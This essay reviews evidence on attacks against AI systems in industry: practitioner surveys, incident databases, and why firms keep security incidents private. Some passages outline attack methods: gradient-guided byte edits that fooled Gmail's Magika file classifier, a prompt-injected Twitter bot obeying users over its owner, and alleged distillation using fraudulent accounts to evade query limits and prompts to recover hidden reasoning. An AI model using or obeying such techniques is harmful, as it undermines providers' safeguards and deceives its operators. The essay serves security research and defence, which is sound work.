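Practitioners can reply that they chose not to deal with these attacks. Seven of the 15 European interviewees doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to attack their models, and one who worked in medicine couldn't think who would benefit. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were malware and spearphishing (fraudulent messages aimed at a specific person), and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". A firm with a limited budget has good reason to deal with phishing first.

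Other findings suggest that firms pay attention when they feel threatened. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, the number of defences depended on whether a firm had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. In the Upwork interviews, the only person who remembered an assigned task explicitly including these attacks worked for a defence contractor.

The same contractor thought that adequate protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and cost millions of dollars a year. If a successful attack would cost $20 million, even a team that stops every attack for $2 million a year is worth hiring only if the chance of an attack is above 10% a year. Some defences also make a model less accurate. An analyst said a bank would not accept this, because less accurate predictions would lose it money. The bank would lose this money every day, even if no one attacked.

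This defence of the firms is reasonable, but it requires them to have a rough idea of the risk, and some practitioners had a mistaken one. One contractor, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. But an attacker can build them by sending queries from outside. A firm that leaves such a system undefended because of this belief has misjudged the risk rather than chosen to spend its budget elsewhere.

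The argument also works better for some attacks than for others. Fraud eventually shows up in a firm's accounts, so the firm can estimate its losses even if it never learns how the fraudsters fooled the model. But the firm may never notice a loss if a competitor copies the model, or if someone discovers whose medical records it was trained on.

Mink and colleagues accept that today's defences may not last. They recommend that firms set up simple monitoring and decide clearly who is responsible, rather than buy every defence in the literature. Both steps are much cheaper than a team of specialists, and monitoring would give a firm some of the evidence it needs to decide whether to spend more.

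### Whether training helps

If ignorance is the main problem, people who have studied security should worry more about attacks on AI, and teaching should help. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) examines both ideas in two small studies. The researchers recruited some participants at a conference in March 2023, so the paper is a poor guide to what practitioners know now.

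They surveyed 12 professionals online and then gave 15 students two "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden code. The students represent academia in the paper's title, but only one was a doctoral candidate, so the study compares professionals with students rather than with academic researchers.

| Group | Hypothesis | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Their background affects their concern about attacks | Supported for security education, security experience and privacy education, but not for machine learning |
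| Professionals | They use capture-the-flag challenges to learn about attacks | Not supported |
| Professionals | Industry's security policies follow good practice for these attacks | Not supported |
| Professionals | Accuracy, time and performance matter when firms adopt protections | Supported |
| Professionals | Non-technical factors such as ethics and money matter too | Supported |
| Students | Their field of study affects whether they like to learn through such challenges | Supported |
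| Students | Their past use of such challenges affects it | Not supported |

The main result, that a background in security goes with greater concern, rests on a statistical error. Fisher's exact test should give the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if no link really existed. Kakkad and colleagues used a formula that gives the probability of only one exact set of answers, leaving out others that would show an equally strong or stronger link. The correct p-values, calculated from their tables, are about 0.07 for security education, 0.8 for security experience and 0.7 for privacy education, all above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

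The answers don't clearly follow the expected pattern. Only one of the seven professionals with a security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without one. With 12 people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The conclusion about industry's policies is also weakly supported, since it is based largely on five professionals having encountered security problems in machine-learning projects. The paper also describes the 2021 survey of 83 practitioners as interviews with 72.

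The student results have similar limits. The researchers used the same faulty formula for the students' field of study, and only one of the 15 had never used a capture-the-flag platform, which left almost nobody to compare with the rest. The challenges were more informative. Twelve students solved the first, in which they fed sentences to a classifier until it became confident. None solved the second, which gave them 15 minutes to carry out a real poisoning attack on a bakery's chatbot so that it would misread orders for one kind of cookie. Afterwards, more of the students agreed that machine learning and security were connected. An exercise like this can make people aware of an attack, but the study did not test whether they would then protect a real system better.

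### Why firms leave academic tools unused

A practitioner who knows about an attack still needs a defence that works in a product. Several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed found academic papers hard to read and harder to apply. One had to read a paper three or four times to follow it, and another said reproducing published results was never straightforward. None of them knew of the free tools researchers had released for testing models. Many wanted protection to come with the software libraries and cloud services they already used.

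Suppliers have since done some of this for AI agents. Most of the products that Wang and colleagues compared let users limit what an agent can access. Firms can use these settings more easily than they can apply a research paper, but someone in the firm still has to choose them well.

The best account of why firms turn down academic tools is *Bridging the Gap* (Wan, Saxe et al., 2024), which studies a neighbouring field, the use of AI to find and repair flaws in ordinary software. Four of its seven authors worked at Meta, including Joshua Saxe, who had taken part in the 2022 Twitter argument while at Sophos. The paper draws on the authors' own experience and half-hour interviews with ten practitioners, and gives three reasons for the firms' caution.

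The practitioners lacked confidence in the tools. A large company often has separate teams for different kinds of flaws, and each team wants a tool that is excellent at finding the kind it handles. Academics usually offered one model for all kinds of flaws and reported its average performance. In one evaluation that Wan and colleagues cite, the leading models agreed on only 7% of the test data. AI models have since become far better at finding software flaws, so this objection is probably weaker today.

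The tools were also difficult to adapt. Teams within a single company write code in different styles and accept different levels of risk, so they need to adjust a tool to their own products. Often they couldn't obtain the tools at all. Of 55 papers on finding flaws with deep learning, only about a quarter came with a publicly available tool, and more than a quarter of those tools didn't work.

It was also unclear how much work a detector would create for a firm, partly because researchers often tested their models on data in which half the samples contained a flaw. Suppose a detector catches 90% of flawed pieces of code and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. In a balanced test, nine out of ten warnings are correct. In a company where one piece in 100 is flawed, checking 10,000 pieces would produce 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones, or 11 false warnings for every correct one. Wan and colleagues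 say that a firm is unlikely to adopt a tool that raises ten false alarms for each moderately serious flaw, because the firm's engineers have to check them all. The same arithmetic applies to a filter that searches for a few adversarial examples among millions of ordinary inputs.

They want researchers to test on realistic data and to count the cost of staff time. They admit that this would mean extra work, for which peer reviewers might give little credit.

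## Which attacks happen in practice

Whether a firm can safely ignore attacks on its AI depends on how often they happen, and few people have tried to count them. Kathrin Grosse and several co-authors have made the most persistent attempt, with two surveys of practitioners and a small database of incidents. Their work mostly concerns ordinary firms and predates the spread of AI agents.

### What practitioners had seen

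In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system at work. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of these reported more than four incidents. When the researchers asked what had happened, most of the cases turned out not to be circumventions of an AI system or were too vague to classify.

| What the 24 people described | Replies |
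|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

Five people, 3.6% of the sample, described an attack of the kind researchers study, and some of these cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. For one of the two poisoning cases, the respondent said little more than that someone had retrained models to give false outputs. The other respondent described in detail how a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. These employees already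 had access to the data and needed no technique from a research paper.

Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The 139 people weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. They included 35 academics with no industry experience, who were unlikely to encounter an attack. If none of those academics reported one, the share among the other 104 people was 4.8%. Some of the nine vague replies may also have been about real attacks.

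To check how seriously to take respondents' worries, Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack in their survey alongside the real ones. In it, a pattern in the training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said it concerned them greatly. Reports of attacks people have seen are therefore better evidence than their fears, although people can also misjudge what they have seen. One respondent recalled "something kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a very common family of malware had distorted a model's training, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

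### Ordinary security failures

Published accounts of attacks on AI often leave out crucial details about the company and the system, which makes it hard to tell what the attacker wanted. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones in a database of 32 incidents. Many happened because someone neglected established good practice in security or privacy. For direct attacks on AI, the researchers thought access control might help, but they found little scientific work on what good practice would be. They gathered cases from wherever they could, so the database can show how incidents happen but not how common they are.

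Attacks on AI systems can exploit weaknesses that any kind of software can have, such as a missing permission check. In a case known as ShadowRay, the target was Ray, software that spreads AI work over many computers. According to MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), one of Ray's interfaces accepted jobs without checking whether the sender had permission. People disagreed about whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans didn't look for it, and unknown attackers exploited it.

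Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (2024), used a stricter test that would exclude ShadowRay. In November 2023 they searched six public databases for real events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI itself and demonstrably caused harm. Six incidents fully met the test, and another 27, mostly harmless demonstrations, met it in part. Eight more had too little detail to judge.

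The most costly of the six was a fraud against a Chinese local government's tax system. The criminals hijacked a camera feed to get past its facial recognition and collected $77 million through false invoices. In two other cases, people got banned material past the filters of Facebook and TikTok by making small changes to posts or uploading many versions of a video. In another, people poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay. One case arguably fails the researchers' own test, because the attackers exploited the software supply chain rather than a weakness in a model. They replaced a software package used by PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with a malicious one.

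The attacks in the six cases look similar to the simple tricks that got phishing pages past the detector in the 2022 case study. The case summaries contain no sign that anyone calculated a gradient.

### What outsiders can reach

In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what people outside the company could see, change or query, and compared the answers with what researchers assume in their papers. They examined six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference (working out a property of the training data from the model's parameters). Each was possible against at least some of the systems.

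About 35% of respondents gave outsiders enough access for black-box evasion, and a similar share gave enough for model stealing. Only 4.1% gave the access that white-box evasion requires, and 6.6% let outsiders reach the training data directly. A quarter gave outsiders no access at all.

Researchers tend to assume that attackers can alter more training data than they are likely to in practice. Of 16 poisoning papers in a review that Grosse and colleagues used, 13 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed even more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed 10% to 30%. Outsiders can usually tamper with a firm's training data most easily through material the firm collects from public sources such as the internet. But 30.3% of the practitioners used no public data for training, and for another 20.4% it made up less than a tenth of their training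 data.

Suppose a firm trains a model on 100,000 examples and takes 8% of them from the web. Even an attacker who controlled all of those pages could alter only 8,000 examples, so an attack that needs to alter 10% of the data is impossible. An attack that needs to alter 1% would require 1,000 examples, or one in eight of those from the web.

Grosse and colleagues also report that the range researchers study most, 10% to 30%, was the least common in practice. Part of that result comes from the questionnaire, whose answer options jumped from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%". A practitioner whose share was 20% had no accurate option, and Grosse and colleagues had to estimate the figures for that range. Attackers also may not need access to the firm's data. Nearly half the respondents adapted a model that someone else had trained, and an attacker could tamper with that model before the firm downloads it.

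The survey found a similar mismatch between the number of queries attacks need and the number practitioners allow. Eight of 11 black-box evasion attacks in another review needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. Most allowed either very few queries or unlimited queries.

This comparison understates how realistic the researchers are, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. The last column of the table below, calculated from the survey's figures, therefore counts every system that allows enough queries. It gives a range because the survey recorded limits only in broad bands.

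| Queries the attack needs | Evasion attacks, out of 11 | Model-stealing papers, out of 40 | Systems that allow enough queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 29–44% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 24–29% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 17–24% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 16–17% |

An attack that needs 1,000 queries can reach about 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100,000 can still reach about 17%. Using fewer queries would therefore let researchers' attacks reach only moderately more systems.

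The true shares could be higher or lower, partly because about 19% of respondents didn't answer the question. The evasion papers count queries for each altered input, while the survey asked for the total over the system's lifetime, so a fraudster trying to get 50 images past a filter might need 50 times as many queries. On the other hand, the survey grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with outsiders, so these figures may leave out a rival who pays for a subscription to copy the model.

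Grosse and colleagues also asked how likely practitioners were to notice an attack. Informative answers would have helped to interpret every count of incidents, but the responses clustered around the middle of a scale from 1 to 100, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

In the slides for a talk on their survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) concluded that research in the field "is not based on practical settings", but added, "We could have been doing worse". Both remarks deserve equal weight, since all six attacks could work somewhere.

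### A calculated attack on Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) has since shown that a calculated attack can get through a large production system. Ten researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, including Nicholas Carlini, attacked Magika, a model that helps protect Gmail. Magika identifies the type of an attached file so that Gmail can send it to the right scanner. A PDF, for example, goes to the scanner for malicious PDFs. An attacker who fools Magika can get the file sent to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise the threat.

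Gmail used the same parameters as the version of Magika that Google had published, so anyone could calculate the model's gradients. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers calculated which of these bytes most influenced the model's output, tried replacements, kept the best one and repeated. They made only changes that left the file working, such as changes to comments. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases.

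The 90% applies to Magika alone, and getting past all of Gmail took more work. The researchers started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs didn't detect. They removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail otherwise seemed to send it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. They also altered the file so that older tools would misidentify its type. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled. The file still opened correctly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to add ".pdf" back to the name.

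Retraining the model and keeping the new parameters secret gave only limited protection. An attack that was built on one version and could change only ten bytes worked on another version 35% of the time, and attackers could do better by training several substitute models. The team developed a stronger defence, which Gmail has adopted. Against it, even an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

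The experiment addresses the complaint that researchers test only isolated models, and it led to a better product. It doesn't show that criminals were using the method. The paper says there are very few cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm in a production system.

### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

There is firmer evidence that people use prompt injection on live systems. One of the six incidents that Tuovinen and Halunen accepted involved a Twitter bot run by remoteli.io, which used a language model to answer messages. Users found they could make it follow their instructions instead of its owner's. The recorded harm was slight, as the bot only behaved in ways its owner hadn't intended. Some of the less clear-cut incidents were more serious, because prompt injection let someone run their own code on the computer hosting the model.

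Suspected attackers now include a company as well as casual Twitter users. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused the Chinese AI company MiniMax of attempting prompt injection against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The article gives no sign that the attempt worked.

These cases show that prompt injection happens, but not how often. Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security, attributes 35.3% of all documented AI incidents to prompt-based exploits. The same page advertises lessons from 16 real cases, but no whole number of cases out of 16 gives 35.3%, so the percentage must be based on something else. A share of documented incidents is also a poor measure of the risk to a particular firm. Anyone on Twitter could see the remoteli.io bot misbehave, but an email assistant that forwards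 a document to an attacker may go unnoticed.

Prompt injection can be as simple as typing a sentence, yet academics study it intensively. This complicates the dispute over whether researchers study the wrong attacks.

### Distillation as model stealing

The accusation against MiniMax was part of a broader advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued on 8 September 2026 about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation means training a less capable model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers also use it legitimately, for example to make cheaper versions of their own models. According to CyberScoop, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

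Some companies allegedly trained their own models on answers from models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. This method closely resembles the model stealing that academics had studied for years.

But the purpose is different from that in academic work, where a successful attacker typically ends up with a copy that gives the same answers as the original, and researchers measure how closely the two match. The Chinese companies already had capable models. They are accused of using Claude's answers to improve particular abilities, such as coding and reasoning, which doesn't require the new model to match Claude on everything.

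Reported model-stealing attacks are also larger than most of those in research papers. Three-quarters of the 40 model-stealing papers in the 2023 comparison needed no more than 100,000 queries. The Next Web reports that Moonshot allegedly took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

Academics usually assume that an attacker can make only a limited number of queries. The accused companies allegedly got around providers' limits by using fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from, and by switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. If a provider allows 10,000 queries per account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can make ten million. The provider then benefits more from detecting that one attacker controls all 1,000 accounts than from a defence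 inside the model.

Some of the alleged techniques targeted the models' behaviour. AI companies often hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, partly to stop competitors from training on it. According to The Next Web, the advisory describes prompts that ask the model to reconstruct how it might have reached an earlier answer, which can recover some of the hidden reasoning.

The evidence comes mainly from the US government, which is competing with China, and from American labs, which are competing with the companies they accuse. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies wrote only that the Chinese state was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

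According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. Google later documented similar attempts against Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic made their own accusations early in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Large-scale extraction therefore seems likely. It is harder for outsiders to tell how much it contributed to the Chinese models, because the labs hold the query records and the accused companies hold the training records.

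If the accusations are right, model stealing has become a serious practical problem for frontier labs, as researchers had warned it could. Ordinary firms may still have been right to dismiss it. In the 2022 survey, 13 people said that model stealing was irrelevant to how they used AI, and a few added that their models changed too often for a copy to be worth much. It can still be irrelevant to, for example, a hospital that predicts its own bed occupancy.

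### Why the counts mislead

An attack appears in a public count only if someone notices it, someone discloses it, and the database's maintainers include it. The likelihood of each step differs so much between attacks that the counts can mislead readers about which attacks are common. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 prompt injections and 1,000 poisonings take place in a year. Victims notice half of the prompt injections and disclose a fifth of those, which gives 100 public cases. They notice 5% of the poisonings and disclose 2% of those, which gives one. A reader of the database would think prompt injection was a hundred times as common as poisoning.

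Distillation is easier to detect than most attacks because the provider can search its records for suspicious customers. A poisoned model may behave normally until the attacker triggers its hidden behaviour.

Tuovinen and Halunen considered four possible reasons why their search found so few incidents: attacks on AI may be rare, victims may hide them, reports may exist outside the databases, or the search terms may have missed relevant reports. They assumed that all four played a part. They found no relevant cases in two databases that cover cybersecurity in general. They also warned that self-driving cars appear often in the records partly because journalists and researchers like to write about them.

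Public databases depend heavily on the press. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compared nine collections as of July 2026. Six drew on media reports, and only one, the database of 32 incidents, used anonymous reports. Journalists are more likely to hear about an abusive chatbot than about a bank's corrupted training data.

The collections also count different things. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as an AI security incident only if it leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a breach of legal rights, so they exclude attacks that a firm stops in time. Other collections include unethical uses of AI, deepfakes or flaws that nobody has exploited. Anyone who combines the collections must decide how to treat incidents caused by the labs' own agents, which involve no attacker.

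Even a large database may contain few relevant cases. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 separate incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so counting reports would overstate the number of incidents fourfold. A breakdown on the database's website lists only 76 incidents under privacy and security, and a privacy leak doesn't necessarily involve an attack. Software assigned these categories. Bieringer and colleagues found a language model of limited use for labeling incidents under their own scheme.

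The OECD's monitor has more than 16,600 entries. One of them, OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), covers the September advisory. Its AI-generated summary presents the alleged theft as fact, and the entry treats the alleged conduct of several companies over about two years as one event. Counting entries therefore gives a campaign of millions of queries the same weight as one embarrassing exchange with a chatbot.

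### What would settle the question

Existing surveys rely on volunteers, so better evidence would start with firms chosen at random. Each firm would have to report how many AI systems it runs and who can access them. Without that information, researchers couldn't tell from ten attacks on chatbots and one on a medical model which system is riskier, because there may be a thousand times as many chatbots.

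Researchers would also need to measure how many attacks the firms miss. With permission, testers could carry out harmless attacks without warning the staff responsible for detecting them. If the staff noticed five of 20 test attacks, their detection rate would be about 25%. If they also noticed three real attacks that year, this rate would suggest about 12 had occurred. The estimate assumes that real attacks are as easy to notice as the tests, so the testers would have to use the crude methods of actual criminals as well as those in research papers.

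For each real attack, investigators would need the altered input or data, the record of queries and an account of how the attacker got access. They could then judge whether the attacker had calculated the change or guessed it, and whether an ordinary measure such as a permission check would have stopped the attack. For distillation, an independent auditor could check the labs' records of suspicious accounts to see how many belonged to legitimate customers. The firms hold nearly all of this information.

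## Why firms keep security problems to themselves

Firms seldom share this information, even with researchers who promise to keep it confidential. Some of their reasons are good, and they apply differently to ordinary companies and frontier labs.

### What happens when researchers ask

Kotulic and Clark (2004), in *Why there aren't more information security research studies*, describe their failed attempt to study how firms manage security risks, a subject with very little evidence from real companies. They built a model of the process and spent considerable time and effort trying to test it in firms, but could not. They published the untested model, along with an account of the problems they had met and advice for others researching such a sensitive subject.

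A study can fail for many reasons, but later researchers had similar trouble. For example, two multinationals refused to take part in the 2021 interviews on attacks against AI.

More recently, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) sought interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* with people who create or use datasets for red teaming language models. Red teaming here means provoking a model to see what harmful output it will produce. They invited 76 people, 16 of them from industry. Three of the 16 agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60.

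That is 19% against 32%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such small groups. The researchers looked for people who had released public datasets or done research on them, so the 16 were probably more open than most of their colleagues. But one of the two lead researchers worked at IBM and the other interned there, and some of those invited may not have wanted to explain their methods to a competitor. Others may have been too busy for an interview of up to an hour. The study also left out datasets about security exploits, which companies might have been even more reluctant to discuss.

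Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed people rather than observing them at work, partly because companies often do their red teaming in confidential settings. They add that academic projects are typically confidential too, but only until publication.

### What attackers could learn

Attackers can use a detailed description of an unfixed flaw to exploit it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

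AI found these weaknesses in cryptography, not in an AI system, but the companies faced the same choice as a lab that discovers a way around its own model's safeguards. The case for restraint is unusually clear here. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so users have to move to different algorithms instead of updating their software for the same one. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect moving their own systems to take until the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, an attacker with the method might be able to harm people who have never dealt with either company.

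Defenders also lose fairly little by not knowing how the attack works. A bank can still follow the companies' advice to adopt the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and which these weaknesses don't affect.

Anthropic has published some findings of this kind. In July 2026 it published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped find (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a production system. The company seems to decide case by case, based on who could be harmed if it publishes.

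However, withholding the details had drawbacks. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards or explained whether the attack weakened them or broke them completely. People online responded with increasingly dire guesses, including that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. University cryptographers, who would normally check a claim like this, have to take the companies' word that the threat isn't immediate.

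Keeping a flaw secret also protects people only until an attacker finds it. Two labs found these weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and the companies themselves point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a flaw takes six months to fix and attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding it on their own, there is about a 74% chance that they won't find it before it is fixed. If their monthly chance is 20%, that falls to 26%.

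Flaws in AI systems may take longer to fix, or may never be fixed. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University and Stanford held in July 2022 for people from industry, universities and government. It notes that a developer may have to retrain a model to remove a weakness, which is expensive and may worsen the model's results on ordinary inputs, and that some weaknesses may have no fix. Developers may therefore leave systems with known flaws online. A published description of those flaws then stays useful to attackers for as long as the system runs.

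Ordinary firms can make the same argument about their defences. A detailed paper on Facebook's four layers of spam defences would have helped spammers. A lab that explained how it recognises the fake accounts used for distillation would also be informing the people who run them. This is a good reason to withhold recent details, but a weak reason to withhold the number of attacks last year.

### Customers, investors and rivals

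Managers also worry about how customers will react to a breach. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) gives examples from the early years of online shopping. A customer backlash after hackers broke into the retailer Egghead.com in 2000 contributed to the company's eventual bankruptcy. In a 2002 report by the research company Jupiter Media Metrix, technology executives were more concerned about the effect of breaches on consumer confidence than about direct financial losses.

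Investors sometimes react too. A 2003 stock market study by Campbell and others found that some breaches led to statistically significant falls in a company's market value. These examples concern ordinary break-ins that became public, and reactions may differ when firms disclose problems with AI. But a manager has to decide whether to disclose before knowing how people will react, and is likely to remember the disasters.

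In September 2026 the two best-known frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, were both preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in record amounts. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models weren't unacceptably dangerous. This gave them a motive to play down security problems, but it doesn't prove that they did, and OpenAI was telling the public at the time that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

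A firm that reports a problem may also look worse than competitors that have the same problem and say nothing. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), which had two co-authors at OpenAI, describes this as a collective action problem. Developers are reluctant to share incidents because they fear for their reputations, especially if they can't trust competitors to share theirs.

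Competitors may also use the information a firm shares. Gal-Or and Ghose give two cases involving CERT, a centre funded by the US government that collects reports of flaws. In January 2003 the company Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of passing information about flaws to outsiders, including potential competitors, and cut ties with it. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. Such cases give firms reason to doubt that a report will stay confidential, even when it goes to an organisation set up to receive it.

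Lucas, a practitioner who took part in a CISA exercise on AI incidents, raises a related concern in *Thoughts*, a set of notes on the exercise. A broad sharing group can include a firm's customers, competitors and suppliers, and a cloud provider might tell a supplier about a flaw that it would rather not mention to a customer. Lucas supports the group but doubts that the lack of a channel is the main obstacle to sharing, and suspects that firms see more risk than benefit in using one.

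### Lawyers and written findings

A written account of what went wrong can become evidence against the firm that commissioned it. In the United States, people who sue a company can usually demand its relevant documents before trial. The company may be able to withhold a document under attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, or work-product immunity, which covers material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

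Firms therefore often put a lawyer in charge of the investigation. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods observed in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (2022) that businesses increasingly call a lawyer first when they suspect a cyber incident. Many of these lawyers advertise themselves as "breach coaches" and coordinate everyone else, including the technical investigators. The researchers thought it unclear how far this changed the investigations.

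Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods were more critical a year later in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), which attributes the lawyers' dominant role partly to their supposed ability to keep the findings confidential. The study draws on interviews with lawyers and with security, risk and insurance professionals. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers said they explicitly tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, such as assessments that marked problems in red. If a consultant never writes the clearest version of a finding, even the firm's own engineers may not get it, let alone outside researchers.

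Since 2020, several courts have refused to protect such reports. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025), a blog post summarising a law firm's advice, lists decisions involving Capital One in 2020, Clark Hill and Rutter's in 2021, and McMenamins in 2023. Clark Hill, a law firm, had commissioned its report through outside lawyers. According to Alston & Bird (2021), another law firm, the court decided that Clark Hill's real aim was to get cybersecurity expertise, not legal advice.

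Lawyers responded to these rulings by advising clients to be more careful about what they put in writing. Alston & Bird recommended separating the ordinary investigation from the legal one and considering the scope, purpose and audience of every written report. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*, the advice that Dissent summarised, tells companies to manage who receives updates on an investigation and how. A client who follows this advice is unlikely to send the report to a university.

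An Australian case gives firms another reason to say little in public. After a data breach, the health insurer Medibank commissioned reports from the consultants Deloitte, which it argued were privileged. The court disagreed because legal advice was not their dominant purpose. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* explains that Medibank had also referred publicly to Deloitte's recommendations and carried them out, which in the court's view undercut its claim to confidentiality and waived any privilege.

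Lawyers can defend their caution as ordinary service to a client. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* warns that a company may have to give documents not protected by privilege to regulators or private plaintiffs, which makes it harder to resolve later disputes on good terms. The risk is real, though the law firms that publish such warnings also sell help with avoiding it. An investigator who expects every sentence to appear in court may also write less candidly.

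Schwarcz and his co-authors propose a new legal privilege for a firm's response to an incident, which the firm would keep even if it shared its findings, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). The privilege would not cover security measures from before the incident, so plaintiffs could still find out whether the firm had neglected basic precautions. The proposal would remove one reason for silence, though the firm would still have to worry about its customers.

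All these cases concern ordinary data breaches. The law on attacks against AI was even less certain when Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023. They thought the US Federal Trade Commission might treat the use of a vulnerable AI system as an unfair business practice, or accuse a company of deception if it advertised a model as robust despite foreseeable weaknesses. No case had yet directly tested the first idea. An internal memo describing such a weakness would be awkward evidence in either kind of case, and a lawyer who can't predict the consequences of an admission has good reason to advise against making one.

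Contracts can prevent a firm from discussing security problems it would otherwise share. A contractor who trains a model on a hospital's records has normally promised to keep the hospital's affairs confidential, and may need permission to describe an attack even in general terms. It's hard to say how often this happens, partly because such contracts are usually confidential too.

### What firms expect to get back

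A firm might accept these risks if researchers could solve its problem. But practitioners had found academic papers and tools hard to use, and Musser and colleagues shared the critics' suspicion that much of the research dealt with unrealistic threats.

Timing makes this worse, since a research project may take a year or more to reach publication. A security manager in the middle of an attack will get more help from a supplier who can respond right away. Some firms also retrain their models continually on new data, so a weakness in the version a researcher studied may have changed or disappeared by the time the paper comes out.

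This reason is weaker for a frontier lab, whose staff read the literature and can quickly test ideas from it. It is also partly circular, because researchers who rarely see a production system will keep producing work that doesn't fit one, which gives firms another reason not to involve them.

Other firms have nothing to report because they never noticed an attack. Some lack the skill to detect one, but Musser and colleagues suggest that they may also lack the incentive. If a firm looks for attacks and finds one, it may have to tell regulators and customers, and it has created a record that a plaintiff could demand. Not looking avoids these legal risks, at least until the damage becomes obvious.

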